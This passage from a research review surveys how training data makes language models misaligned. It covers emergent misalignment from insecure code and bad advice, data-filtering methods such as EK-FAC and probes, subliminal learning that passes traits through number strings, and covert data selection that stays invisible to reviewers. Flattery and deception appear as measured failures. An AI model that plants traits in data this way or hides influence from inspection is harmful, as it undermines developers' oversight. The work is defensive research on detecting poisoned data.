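This feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. It could therefore serve as an early warning, but only after a model has trained on the data, and it doesn't identify the examples responsible.

Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem without any bad answers in the dataset. Wang and colleagues gave the reasoning model o3-mini ordinary questions and rewarded it for inaccurate answers, and it also became misaligned. A map of the questions would show nothing wrong, because the fault was in the reward.

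In these experiments, 35 short training steps on secure code brought the model misaligned by insecure code almost back to normal, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. The researchers therefore recommend that developers prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.

### Can gradients connect insecure code to its effects?

Code with a security flaw and a suggestion to rob a bank have little in common as texts, but training on them might change a model in similar ways. Reddy and colleagues tested this in October 2026, before using their gradient method to build SafeTulu. They took two models fine-tuned on the insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral Small 24B, and collected clearly harmful answers that each model gave to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched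 secure code examples.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking the code examples by this similarity, with insecure examples expected to rank higher. The researchers also repeated the test with the models from before they were fine-tuned on insecure code.

| Model used for gradients | Source of harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
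| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

The result is good for the fine-tuned Mistral but only a little better than guessing for Qwen. Before fine-tuning, neither model's gradients separated the two kinds of code well, so a developer could not have used them to clean the data in advance. Smaller Qwen models that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code gave AUROCs between 0.507 and 0.590.

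Transfer between models was unreliable. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, but Qwen's gradients scored 0.247 with Mistral's answers. At that score, a secure example ranks above a harmful one about three times out of four, so a filter would mostly remove secure code.

Part of the 0.865 may also simply reflect that the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, since a model's gradients tend to be different on examples it has already learned. Repeating the test with a model fine-tuned on the secure code would show how much of the separation comes from this prior training. For now, the method looks more useful for investigating a model that already misbehaves than for screening new data.

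### When removing the suspects changes nothing

Removing the most suspect examples may also fail because the remaining data teach the same behaviour. Rosser and Lee describe this problem in their 2026 Alignment Forum post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They took Olmo 3 7B from before its supervised fine-tuning and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 had used for that stage. They chose seven behaviours that became more common, including bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, left-leaning answers, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

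For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples using several methods:

- A language model read each example and judged whether it might encourage the behaviour.
- A probe scored each example's representation along a direction that separates answers with the behaviour from answers without it.
- Representation-shift methods checked whether fine-tuning had changed the model's representation of an example in the same direction as its representations of prompts that bring out the behaviour.
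- EK-FAC, an influence method with an approximate Hessian, used gradients.

Researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. For most behaviours, no method did better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold text either.

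Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception. Removing the examples that the judge or the probe picked out made the model refuse less. Training a model only on coding problems did not increase its refusals, but adding the examples ranked highest for refusal did. The other behaviours appeared to some degree even with coding problems alone.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that most of these behaviours were already in the model as part of an assistant character, and that almost any chat data brings that character out. This is plausible because the model's earlier training included Tulu data. Just starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" also made it behave more like the fine-tuned model. However, their tests suggest that fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering still didn't remove that behaviour.

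Their model was a rough imitation of the published Olmo model. On their test prompts, it gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Filtering might work differently in a full training run.

### Why filtering works on planted data

The same methods did much better when Rosser and Lee knew where the harm came from. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each ranking to remove half of the mixture.

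| Method | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Representation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all of the bad advice because its faults were visible in the text. EK-FAC removed slightly more bad advice than the representation-shift method but left about twice as much misalignment. Some of that difference may be chance, but it could also mean that some bad examples do more damage than others.

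Kowal and colleagues also had success with planted data, using a method called Concept Influence. It replaces the test answer in an influence function with a direction v that represents a trait such as "evil". The score is

g_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_train,

where g_v is the gradient of v · h, and h is the model's representation of a test prompt.

Two faster methods roughly approximate this formula. Dropping the Hessian and simplifying how a change in parameters affects the representations gives v · (h_training − h_own), the compliance score used in one of the DataShield filters. Also dropping h_own, the representation of the answer the model would have given anyway, leaves v · h_training, called the vector filter. Suppose a training answer scores 0.8 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 0.7. The compliance score is only 0.1 because training on the example would teach the model little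 new, but the vector filter still gives 0.8.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: extreme opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones and retrained. Ranking by Concept Influence changed the models' "evil" scores more predictably than ranking by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training Qwen2.5 7B on the full insecure-code mixture gave a score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small, highly ranked part of it gave about 10.

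The vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. An arithmetic error doesn't look evil, so its representation may align only weakly with the filter's vector. Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are safer when the training data differ greatly from the behaviour of interest, and that representations are enough when the two are close.

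They also tried OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% is toxic. Fine-tuning on all of its English conversations raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8 and did not reduce the model's ability to follow instructions. This is a good result on real data, but the toxic examples were openly harmful, and the researchers discarded 95% of the conversations. Part of the improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score tended to rise with the amount of training data.

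### Some bad examples matter more than others

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) left out the harmless half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to test questions became misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth, ranked by EK-FAC, lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. They repeated each experiment with 12 training runs, so these differences are unlikely to be luck.

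The researchers compared influence with WildGuard, a model that detects harmful text. Removing the fifth of the data that WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference. When they mixed bad advice with good, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Filtering with EK-FAC still reduced misalignment at least as well, so finding every bad example is a different task from finding the ones that do the most damage.

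A language-model judge also scored the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential harm. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these qualities were worse than influence at predicting the effects of training. Paulo and colleagues say they can't convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

Their results also show why filtering can fail when every example is bad. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, was enough to cause as much misalignment as the full dataset. Removing any fifth of the full dataset leaves 4,720 bad examples, about 16 times that number. Wang and colleagues needed a much larger share of bad data to cause misalignment, but the rest of their data consisted of good answers.

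The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Paulo and colleagues also used Olmo 3 7B, but their version had completed supervised fine-tuning and gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, so any new misalignment had to come from the bad advice. Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version and studied habits that many kinds of data could bring out. The standards of success also differed. A fall from 45% to 40% shows that a ranking contains real information, but it would still leave a developer with a badly misaligned model.

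Most successes on real post-training data have involved refusals. Refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter, SafeTulu made models less likely to comply with harmful requests, and the harmful answers traced in OLMo 2 were to requests it had previously refused. Removing a general habit such as flattery or bold text may be much harder.

### Traits that pass through strings of numbers

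Paulo and colleagues also found that an example's influence depends on the model. They ranked the bad advice using Qwen and Llama models and filtered Olmo's training data by these rankings. This had a weaker effect than filtering by Olmo's own ranking. On car advice, the correlations between different models' scores were mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and education advice some were negative. Scores from repeated training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

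Subliminal learning is a more extreme case. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

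*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. A model with different internal connections would not link the same numbers to "cat".

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

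W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation. Qwen normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

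The problem is still relevant despite these limits. LoRA is widely used, including in the experiments of Rosser and Lee, Kowal and colleagues, and Paulo and colleagues. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

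Nobody could find the love of cats by reading the numbers, and a map of the texts would only place them among other numbers. The harm also depends on the student, since the same file can change one student and have no effect on another. A developer therefore needs to know which model wrote the data and what instructions or training that model had received.

Even that record may be incomplete. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists subliminal learning as one of several kinds of covert influence. Another, logit-linear selection, starts with existing preference data and keeps the pairs that best agree with a teacher model that has been told to show a trait. The teacher writes none of the answers, and every pair may look normal, because the influence comes from which pairs remain.

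Nief and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which subliminal learning disappeared when researchers excluded from training the individual tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions. These tokens are a clue to which data is harmful, but finding them requires access to the teacher, which a developer who downloads a dataset may not have.

### Reading the data to forecast the outcome

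In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a dataset and predict what will go wrong if a particular model trains on it. Like the judge in Rosser and Lee's test, the language model relies on the data's content instead of positions on a map, but its forecast is about the dataset as a whole.

To test such forecasts, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including flattery and deception. Some datasets had planted flaws that a safety monitor had missed, some were harmless, and some mixed bad examples into real post-training data. The researchers tested for each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless training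 would cause.

The forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier experiments;
- how consistently the data push a model towards it;
- how strongly the data push towards any kind of failure;
- how often the model chose misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

The two numbers about the data come from a GPT-5 agent, which can search the whole dataset of 1,000 examples and typically reads 100 to 200 of them. The agent writes a short report on harmful patterns, and a language model scores the report. A logistic regression then turns the four numbers into a probability.

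The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 on datasets it had not seen and five models stronger than those used to fit it. Simply asking a leading language model for a forecast gave an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.653. Most of the improvement seems to come from the four numbers, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when its prompt included them, though the regression still gave more accurate probabilities.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a language model decide which examples to remove from 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On the multiple-choice questions, this method led to the least added misalignment for all four models tested, though it tied with an ordinary classifier on one. The results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at random.

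The benefit was also unclear in open-ended conversations. With GPT-4.1, the average rise in misalignment was 0.09 after forecast-based filtering and 0.13 without filtering, a difference within the margin of error. The forecaster had learned to predict multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in a long conversation. It also predicts the effect of a whole dataset, so its forecasts don't necessarily identify which examples to remove.

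In all the datasets meant to cause harm, the harmful patterns were in the text, where a careful reader might notice them. The benchmark has no dataset like the cat-loving teacher's numbers, so its results don't show whether a forecaster could predict subliminal learning.
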